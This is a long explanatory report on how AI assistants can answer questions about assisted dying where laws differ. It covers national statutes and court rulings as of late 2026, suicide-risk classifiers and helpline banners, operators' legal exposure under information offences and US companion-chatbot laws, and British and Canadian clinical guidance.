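# How AI Assistants Should Answer Questions About Assisted Dying When Countries' Laws Differ

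## What assisted dying is, where it is legal, and how the question reaches an AI assistant

In assisted dying, a clinician or another helper ends a person's life, or helps them end it, at their request. Some countries offer it as a medical service with forms, waiting periods and a supervising commission, while in others helping is a serious crime. People in both kinds of country ask about it on AI assistants, the general-purpose chat programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer worldwide. The person asking may be a patient who wants to know whether she qualifies, a son who wants to know what his father's request will involve, a student with an essay due, or someone who has no illness and wants to die tonight. A sensible answer to any of them depends partly on the law where they live, which changed in several places during 2026.

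### Four practices and a quarrel over names

Assisted dying takes two forms. In assisted suicide, the person performs the final act, using means that someone else has provided. In euthanasia, someone else, usually a clinician, performs it at the person's request. Some statutes are based on this distinction. Oregon permits only assisted suicide, while the Belgian act of 2002 defines only euthanasia. In France, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), which became law in August, requires patients to act for themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may act for them.

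Withdrawal of treatment and palliative sedation come up in the same conversations, but both are part of ordinary medicine. Withdrawal of treatment means stopping, or never starting, something that keeps a patient alive, such as a ventilator or dialysis, often because the patient refuses it. The patient then dies of the illness. Many countries that punish assisted dying heavily still require doctors to respect a capable adult's refusal. Palliative sedation means giving medicines that lower a dying patient's awareness when nothing else controls the symptoms. The doctor intends to relieve symptoms, and the disease causes the death. Some ethicists doubt that this distinction from assisted dying holds when doctors keep a patient deeply unconscious until the end and also stop fluids. France gave some patients a legal right to continuous deep sedation in 2016, a decade before its parliament accepted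 assisted dying.

The practices can also overlap. Under the French text, a patient may refuse treatment and then qualify for assisted dying because of the suffering that follows. Still, the distinctions matter in designing an assistant. In both Manchester and Melbourne, "My mother wants to stop dialysis" raises a question about ordinary medical care. An assistant that treats it as a question about assisted dying will describe the wrong law to the family, and one that treats it as a suicide threat will probably drive them away.

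People disagree about what to call assisted dying. British campaigners for a change in the law use "assisted dying" because they think the patient is already dying and chooses only how. Many opponents say "assisted suicide" because they think the softer term hides the fact that the person ends their own life. American supporters prefer "medical aid in dying". Canadian law uses "medical assistance in dying", or MAID, and the Australian states use "voluntary assisted dying". Under Oregon's statute, a death that follows its rules does not count as suicide for any legal purpose, while the much more permissive Dutch statute has "assisted suicide" in its title.

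Choosing a term is also hard for people who take no side. CLADD (2026), a King's College London group that is neutral on legalisation, uses "assisted dying / assisted suicide". The two chambers of the French parliament used different terms in their versions of the same bill. The deputies wrote of a "right to aid in dying". The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’assistance médicale à mourir* changed the phrase to "medical assistance in dying", removed the word "right" from the title, and began with provisions describing situations in which the practice could take place.

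The term a user chooses can affect an AI assistant's answer. A Swiss user who types "assisted suicide" is using the ordinary term for something lawful where she lives. If engineers have tuned the assistant to react to the word "suicide", she may get a different answer from an Australian who asks the same thing about "VAD".

### How the laws differ

Many assisted dying laws cover only people expected to die within a set number of months. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, is the model for many of these laws in the United States. The patient must be an adult with decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Two doctors must confirm that the illness will probably cause death within six months. The patient must make the request both orally and in writing, and must take the lethal medication themselves. About a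 dozen American states now have similar laws. All six Australian states and the Australian Capital Territory also have laws for the terminally ill. The states set limits of six or twelve months, depending on the state and the disease, while the Capital Territory has no fixed limit. New Zealand's law, in force since 2021, sets a limit of six months. Unlike the American states, Australia and New Zealand allow a clinician to administer the medication in at least some circumstances.

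A lot depends on the six-month prognosis, and doctors are not very good at making it. Zubir Ahmed, a British MP and cancer surgeon, told the House of Commons in September 2026 that on six-month prognoses "I am as often wrong as I am right" (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, 2026). Defenders of a limit reply that some boundary has to separate the law from suicide in general, and that two doctors can at least examine a prognosis. People with slow neurological diseases object that the limit is too strict, because by the time they are within six months of death, they may have lost the capacity to ask.

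Since 2002, the Netherlands and Belgium have allowed assisted dying for patients who are not dying. A Dutch doctor must be satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. Belgium has a similar test, but the suffering must come from an incurable condition. Luxembourg and Spain also have laws without a fixed prognosis. Canada's 2016 law covered people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable", and in 2021 Parliament added a second track for people whose death is not, with an assessment period of at least 90 days. Supporters of such laws argue that a person with decades of suffering ahead has, if anything, more reason to ask than one with weeks. Many disability organisations respond that the state then offers death to disabled people in circumstances where it would offer anyone else help to live, and that poor housing or care can drive the request.

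France falls somewhere between these groups. The Assemblée nationale text sets no limit on how many months the patient is expected to live, but it requires a serious, incurable and life-threatening condition in an advanced or terminal phase. It defines "advanced" as an irreversible process in which worsening health affects the patient's quality of life. It is hard to guess how doctors will apply that definition to somebody who may live another three years.

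Switzerland's criminal code punishes helping with a suicide only if the helper has selfish motives. Help given without such motives is lawful, and private associations provide most of it. No federal statute sets up assisted dying as a medical service, and euthanasia remains a crime.

In some other countries, courts acted before legislatures. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised assisted suicide in February 2020, holding that the right to a self-determined death does not depend on being ill. In 2023 the Bundestag rejected both bills that would have regulated the practice. Italy's Constitutional Court made a much narrower exception in 2019, for people who depend on life-sustaining treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court removed penalties for euthanasia in some cases in 1997, and later rulings extended the exception beyond terminal illness and to medically assisted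 suicide. In countries like these, assisted dying can be lawful even when there is no single statute that a patient or a chatbot can look up.

Most countries still prohibit assisted dying. The prohibition in England and Wales is often misunderstood. Suicide has not been a crime there since 1961, but Lexis+'s *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (England and Wales)* explains that encouraging or assisting another person's suicide is an offence under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961. A dying man can therefore legally ask his wife for help, but she may commit an offence if she agrees.

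| Place | Who qualifies | Who takes the final act | Residence rule | Mental illness as the sole condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Terminally ill adults, six-month prognosis | The patient | None since 2023 | Does not qualify |
| Australia (six states and the ACT) | Terminally ill adults; six or twelve months in the states, no number in the ACT | The patient or a clinician; rules vary | Usually a period of local residence, with exceptions | Does not qualify |
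| New Zealand | Terminally ill adults, six-month prognosis | The patient or a clinician | Citizen or permanent resident | Does not qualify |
| France (not yet in use) | Adults with a life-threatening, incurable condition in an advanced or terminal phase | The patient; a doctor or nurse if the patient physically cannot | French national or stable, lawful resident | Does not qualify |
| Netherlands | People with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement | A doctor, or the patient with a doctor's help | None in the statute | Can qualify |
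| Belgium | People with constant, unbearable suffering from an incurable condition | A doctor | None in the statute | Can qualify, with an extra consultation and a wait of at least a month |
| Canada | Adults with a grievous and irremediable condition, whether or not death is near | A doctor or nurse practitioner, or the patient | Eligibility for publicly funded health care | Does not qualify; the exclusion lapses on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament acts |
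| Switzerland | People with capacity; no illness test in the criminal code | The person | None in federal law | Can qualify after a thorough psychiatric assessment |
| Germany | Anyone who decides freely and responsibly | The person | None in the 2020 judgment | Depends on whether the decision is free |
| Italy | People with an irreversible illness and intolerable suffering who depend on life-sustaining treatment | The person | None in the 2019 judgment | Does not qualify |
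| England and Wales | Nobody | Helping is an offence | – | – |

The residence column shows where somebody can travel for an assisted death. Britons go to Switzerland because associations there accept foreigners, and one aim of the English bill's supporters was to end these trips. Most American states with an assisted dying statute still require residence, so a Texan who reads that Oregon accepts non-residents should not assume that California does too.

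Where the last column lists an exclusion for mental illness as the sole condition, a person who has both cancer and depression can still qualify, provided the depression has not taken away their capacity to decide. The exclusions are also worded differently, with Canada's based on the diagnosis and France's on the suffering. Under the French wording, psychological suffering "alone" can never be enough, whatever illness the patient has.

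### The position in December 2026

In June 2025 the House of Commons passed, by 23 votes, a bill to legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults in England and Wales, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords. On 24 April 2026, the bill's last scheduled day, Lord Falconer told peers that it had failed "not on its merits but as a result of procedural wrangling", according to Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026). Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, brought an almost identical bill to the Commons on 17 June. Under that bill, according to the UK government's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), adults reasonably expected to die within six months could request and lawfully receive help to end their lives. Ministers stayed neutral on the principle. Two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each case.

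On 11 September MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. The Associated Press report gives the main arguments on each side. Opponents feared that relatives or others would pressure vulnerable people, and thought the safeguards for disabled people too weak. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had warned of unanswered questions about protecting people with mental illness. Edwards called the existing law "too cruel and too unjust" to stand. CLADD, which does not reject assisted dying in principle, also had doubts about the drafting. It had judged that the earlier text, which it expected Edwards to reuse, was not good law. In *Comment*, a response to the defeat, health-law professor Mullock (2026) expects the debate to continue. As of December 2026, the law is unchanged, and so is the answer for a patient in Leeds.

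The Scottish Parliament backed the general principles of Liam McArthur's assisted dying bill by 70 votes to 56 in May 2025. After months of amendments, members voted it down at the final stage on 17 March 2026, by 69 to 57, according to the Parliament's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* page.

France has legalised assisted dying, but patients cannot yet use the law. The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text on 15 July 2026, and it became Law 2026-794 on 18 August. The legal department of the Paris public hospitals explains in AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) that the law is in force, but doctors cannot apply it until the government publishes decrees on the procedure, a supervisory commission and a records system. Lombard's *Lois sur la fin de vie* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected start. An assistant that tells a patient in Lyon "assisted dying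 is now legal in France" is correct, but may send her to a doctor who cannot yet act on her request.

The procedure will be quick by international standards. The patient applies to a doctor in person, since the Assemblée nationale text does not allow requests to be made or confirmed by video consultation. The doctor consults at least one specialist who is not treating the patient and one other care worker, then gives a reasoned decision within fifteen days of the formal request. The patient must wait at least two more days before confirming. If more than three months pass between the decision and the confirmation, the doctor checks again that the choice is free and informed. According to AP-HP, the Constitutional Council added three interpretations before the law took effect: pharmacists need not take part; a private institution may refuse to host the procedure where it plainly conflicts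 with the institution's mission, provided that others can meet local need; and when the patient is under legal protection, the doctor must take the guardian's observations into account.

Canada is moving to narrow one part of its law. When Parliament opened the second track in 2021, it excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness, and meant the exclusion to last two years. It then extended the exclusion by one year in 2023 and by three in 2024. *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026) recounts this history from the perspective of people who want the exclusion to end. On 7 October 2026, Justice Minister Sean Fraser announced that the government would make the exclusion indefinite (Van Dyk, 2026, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*). He introduced a bill to do so on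 27 October (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The government also planned to allow advance directives, in which people set out their wishes before they lose capacity (Morrison, 2026, *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID in cases*). Unless Parliament passes the bill in time, the exclusion ends on 17 March 2027.

Other places have passed assisted dying laws since the middle of 2025. Illinois's governor signed a law on the Oregon model in December 2025, and it took effect in September 2026. New York's governor signed one in February 2026, to take effect six months later. It covers only state residents and adds a compulsory mental health evaluation. Uruguay's parliament legalised euthanasia in October 2025 for adults with incurable conditions and unbearable suffering, without a prognosis limit. Slovenia's parliament passed a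 law in July 2025, but voters rejected it in a referendum that November.

### What shapes an assistant's reply

Several parts of a chat assistant can shape what appears on the screen, and a company can adjust each one separately, though the assistant looks like a single system to the user.

The first is trained behaviour. A company trains a language model on a very large body of text, then trains it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This leaves the model with strong habits, such as replying gently and offering a helpline when somebody mentions wanting to die. To change how it handles assisted dying, engineers have to retrain it or steer it from outside, because the model has no line on the subject that they can edit. Training also determines what information the model has about the world. If the training text stopped in the summer of 2025, it would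 include the recent news that the Commons had passed an assisted dying bill and that Slovenia had legalised the practice, but nothing later. Web search can correct this if the assistant has it and uses it.

The second part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company, or a business using its model, places before the conversation. Users normally do not see it. A hospice might write that most users are patients or relatives who want frank information, while a homework app for teenagers would need very different instructions. The prompt can also supply facts the model would otherwise lack, such as today's date or the user's country. Changing it takes minutes, so it is the natural place for a correction when a parliament votes to change the law. But a strong habit from training can override a weak instruction in the prompt.

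Many products add a classifier, a small separate model that scores a message or a whole conversation for signs of suicide risk. Engineers choose the score at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more cancer patients, novelists and medical students who are not. A higher one flags fewer of both. Depending on the product, a more cautious model may then take over the conversation, the system may hold back an answer, or a human reviewer may look at the conversation. Unless engineers have built local law into the classifier, a sentence about wanting to die gets much the same score where assisted dying is legal as where it is not.

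The most visible consequence is often an on-screen banner with a helpline number or a button to call one. The product, rather than the model, usually adds the banner when the classifier's score passes a set threshold, and the model may receive no information that it is there.

Suppose a woman in Perth writes that her doctors have given her four months to live and asks how to apply for voluntary assisted dying. If the system prompt includes her country, the model can start from Australian law. Otherwise it has to guess, ask, or describe several legal systems at once. The classifier also scores her message, and the words "four months" and "dying" may push the score above the threshold for showing a suicide helpline box. She could then see an accurate explanation of the Western Australian process underneath a box urging her to call the helpline, even though the model answered properly and the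 classifier worked as configured. She may well read the combination as a judgement on her, although another person who sent the same words might badly need that number. A response policy, the written rules for how an assistant should answer a class of questions, has to cover all of these parts, because a rule about the model's wording alone would not affect the box.

Even when every part works as designed, the user's words may not show what they need. Take "I want someone to help me end my life." From a woman with advanced cancer in Melbourne, this can begin a lawful request to a health service. A man with the same cancer in Manchester would be asking for help that is a crime to give. From a student in either city whose relationship ended this evening, it is a sign of crisis, and he would not be eligible for assisted dying in either place. These situations can also overlap, since the woman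 in Melbourne may meet every legal condition and still be in danger tonight. The assistant has to reply to all of them, often before it can tell who is writing.

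## What the law says about giving information on assisted dying and suicide

A company writing rules for an AI assistant has to answer three separate legal questions: whether anyone may help a user die, whether anyone may give her information about assisted dying, and whether the company must step in when she writes that she wants to die. The answer to one does not settle the others. In England, helping someone die is a crime, but anyone may explain how Swiss assisted-dying associations work. Western Australia provides assisted dying as a health service, yet a doctor there who explains part of it over the phone risks federal prosecution. California allows assisted dying, and since January 2026 it has required operators of some chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Whether a request for lawful assisted dying counts as expressing suicidal thoughts is open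 to interpretation.

### Australia: lawful in the clinic, risky on the phone

In 2005 Australia's federal parliament set out to stop websites and forums from urging people to kill themselves. Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Suicide Related Material Offences) Act 2005* (2005) created offences of using a "carriage service", which includes phone calls, email, video calls and nearly anything else online, for suicide-related material. One offence covers material that counsels or incites suicide, and another covers material that promotes a particular method or gives instruction in it. Prosecutors must also prove intent, for example that the sender meant the material to be used to incite or carry out a suicide. The Act also punishes people who produce or possess such material so that they or others can commit those offences. The maximum fine is 1,000 penalty units, or about A$364,000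 at the current rate, according to National Secular Lobby's *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026), an explainer from a group that wants the law changed.

The Act protects advocacy of law reform and public debate about euthanasia, as long as the speaker has none of those intentions. According to Parliament of Australia's *Overview of the bill* (2004), the explanatory memorandum to an earlier version of the bill said that research and prevention material was also expected to fall outside the offences.

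Assisted dying was illegal throughout Australia when the federal offences were created. The federal Parliament did not amend them when the states began to legalise it, starting with Victoria in 2017, and the Criminal Code does not define "suicide". Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor authorised to assess patients under the Victorian Act, asked the Federal Court to declare that the word did not cover a lawful assisted death. In *Carr v Attorney-General (Cth)*, decided on 30 November 2023, Justice Abraham declared that it did. She began with dictionary definitions, which describe suicide as intentionally taking one's own life and make no exceptions. Because the Australian Constitution gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, Victoria's permission for doctors to give certain information has no effect when they give it by phone or online, though they may still give it in person.

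Sources differ on how much the ruling forbids. Talakovski (2026), in *VAD telehealth reform an 'issue of equity'*, describes assisted dying consultations by telehealth as illegal, and the National Secular Lobby advises that doctors cannot safely assess a patient that way. The passages of the judgment reproduced in Law and Religion Australia's *Voluntary assisted dying laws partly invalid* (2023), a blog post by an opponent of assisted dying who welcomed the result, are narrower. In them, the judge says the conflict arises from information that amounts to instruction on a particular method, which the Victorian Act requires a doctor to give before prescribing. She does not say in those passages that it is an offence to list the eligibility rules or give out a phone number. But a consultation moves easily from general information to instruction, and each call or email could be a separate offence,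 so it is understandable that doctors also avoid discussions that may be lawful.

The woman in Perth who asked how to apply can see a doctor in person if she is well enough to travel or the doctor will come to her, but she can only reach an AI assistant through a carriage service. Western Australia's assisted dying law provides for telehealth, but the federal offence overrides that provision and would override any state permission a chatbot company tried to rely on. The company is probably safe if its assistant explains who qualifies, what the safeguards are and how to contact the state's service, because that information doesn't teach a method and the company doesn't intend her to die. Telling her that an assisted death was the right choice for her would be much closer to counselling suicide, as the court interprets the term. Instructions for the final act would clearly fall within the method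 offence. Courts have not tested how intent would be established in such a case. A language model has no intent that a court could examine, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company or its staff had it.

Reform has stalled. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed an exemption for lawful assisted dying in a 2024 bill, *Criminal Code Amendment (Telecommunications Offences for Suicide Related Material)*. When she tried to revive it on 11 August 2026, the House voted 74 to 12 to shut down debate. The Greens introduced a bill in the Senate two days later, but it has not progressed. In late October the health ministers of four states and the Australian Capital Territory asked the federal government to act, arguing that rural patients must choose between repeated, costly travel and no access. Labor's national conference had backed reform in July, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese opposed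 it, citing "the potential for misuse", as Talakovski reports. The offences still serve their original purpose, so any exemption has to leave them usable against people who push strangers towards suicide.

Separate Australian industry codes, in effect since March 2026, require providers of AI companion chatbots to keep children away from material that encourages suicide. These codes concern the providers' duty to protect users and do not change *Carr*.

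### England and Wales: purpose and practical help

To convict someone under section 2 of the Suicide Act, prosecutors must prove that the person did an act capable of encouraging or assisting a suicide, and intended to encourage or assist one. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. Since amendments that took effect in 2010, prosecutors need not show that anyone died by suicide or attempted it. The accused also need not have known or identified the person they encouraged, so the offence can cover people who write websites.

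The courts had already considered published information in *Attorney-General v Able*, reported in 1984. The Voluntary Euthanasia Society had supplied its members with a booklet that included information on suicide methods, and the Attorney-General wanted a declaration that this was a crime. Mr Justice Woolf refused to make one. He held that supplying the booklet could be an offence, but only if the supplier intended it to help someone who was contemplating suicide, so the content of a text does not decide the matter alone. The prosecution would have to prove this intent case by case. At that time, it also had to prove that a reader had in fact been helped or encouraged to attempt suicide.

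Under this test, an assistant may tell a man in Manchester what English law forbids, how MPs have voted and which countries offer assisted dying to foreigners. All of this is in the newspapers, and a company that publishes it is not trying to bring about his death. The risk grows as the help becomes more practical and more personal. Current assistants can fill in forms and book travel. If one arranged a trip to Zurich for a user who had explained why he was going, that act would be capable of assisting a suicide, and the company would have to argue that it did not intend to assist one. No English court appears to have decided such a case.

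Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring a charge, and the Director's published policy lists factors for and against doing so. A relative who acts wholly out of compassion, gives minor help reluctantly and tries to dissuade the person has a good chance of avoiding prosecution. The policy is much less favourable to a company. Factors in favour of prosecution include that the suspect did not know the victim and supplied specific information through, for example, a website, and that the suspect helped several people who did not know one another. Those two factors were aimed at the operators of suicide websites, but they also describe how a chatbot works. Scotland has no equivalent of section 2, so prosecutors there would have to rely on the law of homicide.

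The Online Safety Act 2023 treats encouraging or assisting suicide as a priority offence, so a service within its scope must assess the risk of such content and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use must also prevent them from seeing content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, even if the content is not criminal. Neutral reporting on assisted dying falls into neither category. The Act is more helpful than the Suicide Act on intent, because it tells a provider judging whether a bot's content is illegal to consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot.

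Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that let users share generated material with each other and chatbots that search several websites. A chatbot that does neither could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the illegal-content duties, so a company should check what has changed since then before assuming its chatbot is exempt. For large search engines, Ofcom's code already recommends showing crisis information in response to queries about suicide. This recommendation is the closest British equivalent to the duty that American states have imposed on companion chatbots.

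### France and Canada: when the law protects information

French patients now have a statutory right to information about assisted dying. The Assemblée nationale text guarantees it "in a form understandable by all" and exempts people who take part in the procedure under the law's conditions from criminal liability. Neither provision was written for chatbots, but an assistant that explains the new law is at least acting in line with its aim of informing patients.

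The older offences remain. In its 2006 reply to Bourg-Broc's *Question écrite n° 76353*, the government said that inciting someone to suicide carried a penalty of three years in prison and a €45,000 fine if the person died or attempted suicide. The same penalty applied to publicity for products or methods of suicide. Lorho, Bentz and colleagues (2025) argued in *Amendement N° AS836* that pressing a patient to ask for assisted dying would not count as incitement, because the government had refused to classify assisted dying as assisted suicide. They wanted to add assisted dying to the incitement offence. Deputies rejected the amendment, but it is unclear whether they thought there was no gap in the law or did not mind it.

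Parliament also considered two offences specific to assisted dying. One, modelled on the French offence of obstructing abortion, would have punished obstruction with up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. It covered online claims intended to deter people by misleading them about the medical consequences, according to the wording that Di Filippo, Corneloup and colleagues quoted in a proposal to narrow it. The other would have punished pressuring a person to ask for assisted dying with up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Dubré-Chirat, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° AS60*, proposed deleting both to reach a compromise that could pass. Firmin Le Bodo (2026), in *Amendement N° AS481*, added that keeping one without the other would unbalance the law. The final text contains neither, so no special obstruction offence applies if an assistant wrongly tells a patient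 in Lyon that assisted dying is still banned.

Canadian law addresses information more directly. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to counsel or aid suicide, then states "for greater certainty" that health professionals commit no offence by giving information on lawful medical assistance in dying. The phrase suggests that Parliament thought giving such information was already lawful. But the clause names only health professionals, so it does not protect a chatbot company, although the company can use it to support a legal argument. The bill *Preventing Coercion of Persons Not Seeking Medical Assistance in Dying Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) had reached second reading in April 2026.

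### The American chatbot laws

The American constitution protects speech about suicide more strongly. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that punished "advising" or "encouraging" suicide. It kept the ban on "assisting", which it held could include speech that directly enables a particular person's suicide. General information about an aid-in-dying statute is very different from such speech. The newer state laws instead set out what operators' products must do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

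California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots". Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes these as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes customer service bots, among others. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also submit a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes the number of referrals, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* and the official digest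 in California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, which took effect on 5 November 2025, forbids anyone to operate an "AI companion" without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation. When the system detects it, the operator must show the user a notification that refers them to a crisis service such as the 988 line. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the statute does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond making the referral.

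These laws may cover general-purpose assistants. New York's definition is based on behaviour, such as remembering earlier sessions and starting emotional conversations, and EACCNY lists systems used primarily for research or technical assistance among the exclusions. A company could reasonably argue that its assistant falls outside that definition. California's definition is based on what the system is capable of, and an assistant that remembers its users and comforts them is plainly capable of meeting a social need. The industry seems to read it that way too. In an analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that a broadband trade association called the California definition too broad and preferred New York's. A company with users in both states would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

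Such duties could extend to interrupting conversations, as in that later bill, AB 1988. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the version amended in April 2026 would require a pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. The chatbot could then produce nothing more until a human moderator had reviewed the context. For someone in a suicidal crisis, the pause might bring a person into the conversation, or it might cut off the only conversation they were having. A dying woman who mentioned her planned death twice in three days could lose access to the assistant while filling in a form.

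More states followed in 2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes an Oregon law, effective in January 2027, that requires operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation and interrupt with a crisis referral. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington and Nebraska have also passed chatbot safety laws. The ABA Journal reports that Texas has prohibited using AI to encourage self-harm, and that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at curbing state regulation of AI. Such an order does not repeal a state statute, so operators still have to comply.

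### Is aid in dying "suicide" under a chatbot law?

Oregon and California each have an aid-in-dying statute and a chatbot law with duties concerning suicide. California's End of Life Option Act provides that actions taken in accordance with it do not, "for any purposes," constitute suicide under the law. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act uses almost the same words. A company might therefore argue that a conversation about lawful aid in dying can never trigger the chatbot duties.

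The argument is good when the assistant is only giving information. SB 243 is part of California law, so "any purposes" should include that bill's purposes, and courts try to read a state's statutes consistently. It would be odd for the legislature to require chatbots to suppress accurate information about a medical service it had created. An operator that lets its assistant explain the End of Life Option Act therefore has a strong answer to the charge of producing "suicide content".

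The clause is a much weaker reason never to make a referral. It covers "actions taken in accordance with" the Act, such as a formal request to a doctor. A user who tells a chatbot that he wants what dying patients get has taken no such action, and the operator does not know whether he is ill. The chatbot duty also depends on the thoughts a user expresses, while the clause reclassifies acts and deaths. A user may be partway through the legal process and also be thinking of killing herself tonight by other means.

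The New York aid-in-dying bill that legislators passed in 2025 partly addressed this by providing that a request for medication under the bill does not by itself make a patient "suicidal". The governor signed an amended version, so a lawyer should check the clause as enacted. Such wording is directly relevant to a law that requires operators to detect suicidal ideation, but it covers a patient's request under the statute, not a message to a chatbot. No chatbot law is known to settle the matter expressly, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

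*Carr* also shows that a state clause saying assisted dying is not suicide may have no effect on federal law. Western Australia's assisted dying law has such a clause, but it applies only for the purposes of state law, and the offence in *Carr* was federal. An American state's clause would likewise have no effect on a chatbot law passed by Congress. In 1997, Congress barred federal funding for assisted suicide, including the practice that Oregon's statute says is not suicide.

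Until a court or legislature decides whether questions about assisted dying require a referral, the safest legal course for operators is to attach a helpline to every mention of the subject. An operator can face a claim for leaving out a referral, but none of these laws penalises an unnecessary one. The California and New York laws don't explicitly require a helpline every time, however. An operator could defensibly read both as allowing it to answer a bare question about eligibility without a referral, as long as it gives one whenever the user also expresses suicidal thoughts.

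The table assumes that the assistant withholds method information everywhere.

| Place | May | Must | Must not | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Explain eligibility and safeguards, give official contacts, discuss reform | Companion services: keep children from material encouraging suicide | Counsel or incite suicide, which includes lawful assisted dying | Whose intent counts when a model writes the text; when explanation becomes counselling |
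| England and Wales | Explain English and foreign law and the public debate | Services under the Online Safety Act: reduce illegal content and protect children | Intentionally encourage or assist suicide | Company liability for generated text; practical help with travel |
| France | Explain the new law and that patients cannot yet use it | No chatbot referral duty in the assisted dying law | Incite suicide or publicise means of it | Whether urging someone to request assisted dying is incitement |
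| Canada | Explain lawful medical assistance in dying | No chatbot referral duty in the Criminal Code provisions | Counsel or aid suicide | Whether chatbots share the position of health professionals |
| California | Explain the End of Life Option Act | Companion chatbots: publish a protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts; report from July 2027 | Produce suicide content | Whether general assistants are covered; whether a request for aid in dying triggers a referral |
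| New York | Explain the state's aid-in-dying law | AI companions: make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation, and refer | Operate without a protocol | The same two points; what counts as an "expression" |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Explain the Death with Dignity Act | Companion chatbots: detect suicidal ideation and interrupt with a referral | Omit the required safeguards | How the duty fits with the "not suicide" clause |

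## What clinicians and crisis lines are told to do

Professional bodies have written detailed advice for doctors on how to reply when a patient asks for help to die. Guidance from Britain, where assisted dying is a crime, and from Canada, where it is a medical service, gives doctors much the same advice, which is to listen, find out why the patient is asking, and explain what care is available. The two countries differ on what the doctor may say or do next.

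### When a patient asks in Britain

The British Medical Association (BMA), the trade union and professional body for UK doctors, covers explicit requests for help to die in *Responding to patient requests for assisted dying* (2025). Under this guidance, the doctor should set aside enough time, acknowledge the request and answer the patient's questions honestly. She should explain that helping the patient die would be a crime, with serious consequences for her or anyone else who did it. She should then describe what she can lawfully offer, including pain relief, symptom control and the option of no treatment at all.

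The doctor also explores why the patient is asking. The wish may come from a badly controlled symptom, fear of what lies ahead, practical problems at home or depression, and each needs a different response. The BMA suggests reviewing the patient's care, looking for practical changes that would improve his life, and bringing in palliative care specialists, mental health colleagues or a chaplain. The doctor keeps her own opinion of assisted dying out of the conversation. Sometimes she will find nothing she can fix, and the patient will still want to die. She cannot do what he asks, but the BMA says she must not abandon him.

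The BMA tells doctors to say no more about assisted dying than that encouraging or assisting a suicide is an offence. They should not suggest going abroad, hand out literature, write a medical report specifically for an assisted death overseas, or put the patient in touch with organisations that promote assisted dying. But a patient can request his own records without giving a reason, and the doctor must supply them even if she knows he wants them for a Swiss association. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, considers supplying them either lawful or too distant from the death to call her fitness to practise into question.

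The limit on information is tighter than the law seems to require. The BMA quotes Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, who wrote in 2014 that the law does not oblige doctors "to keep a patient in ignorance of the truth". The BMA is cautious because the offence has no clear boundary, and because prosecutors in England and Wales count it against a doctor if she was caring for the person who died and may have influenced him.

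An assistant need not apply this limit to general facts about other countries' laws. The limit makes more sense for personal help, such as compiling a medical summary for a Swiss association, which closely resembles the report that the BMA tells doctors not to write.

### When a patient asks in Canada

Health Canada's *Model Practice Standard for Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)* (2023) is the national template. It binds doctors only where provincial regulators adopt its provisions, as the Protection of Conscience Project's *Submission to Canadian Regulatory Authorities and Ministers of Health* (2023) points out. One part is out of date because it was written when mental illness alone was expected to qualify from March 2024.

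In Ontario, a patient can make a first request for medical assistance in dying (MAID) in almost any form, including a text message. But the Government of Ontario says the request must be more than an inquiry or a request for information, so a patient who asks her doctor how MAID works has not requested it. AI companies could usefully make the same distinction, since a user who asks about the rules has not said that she wants to die.

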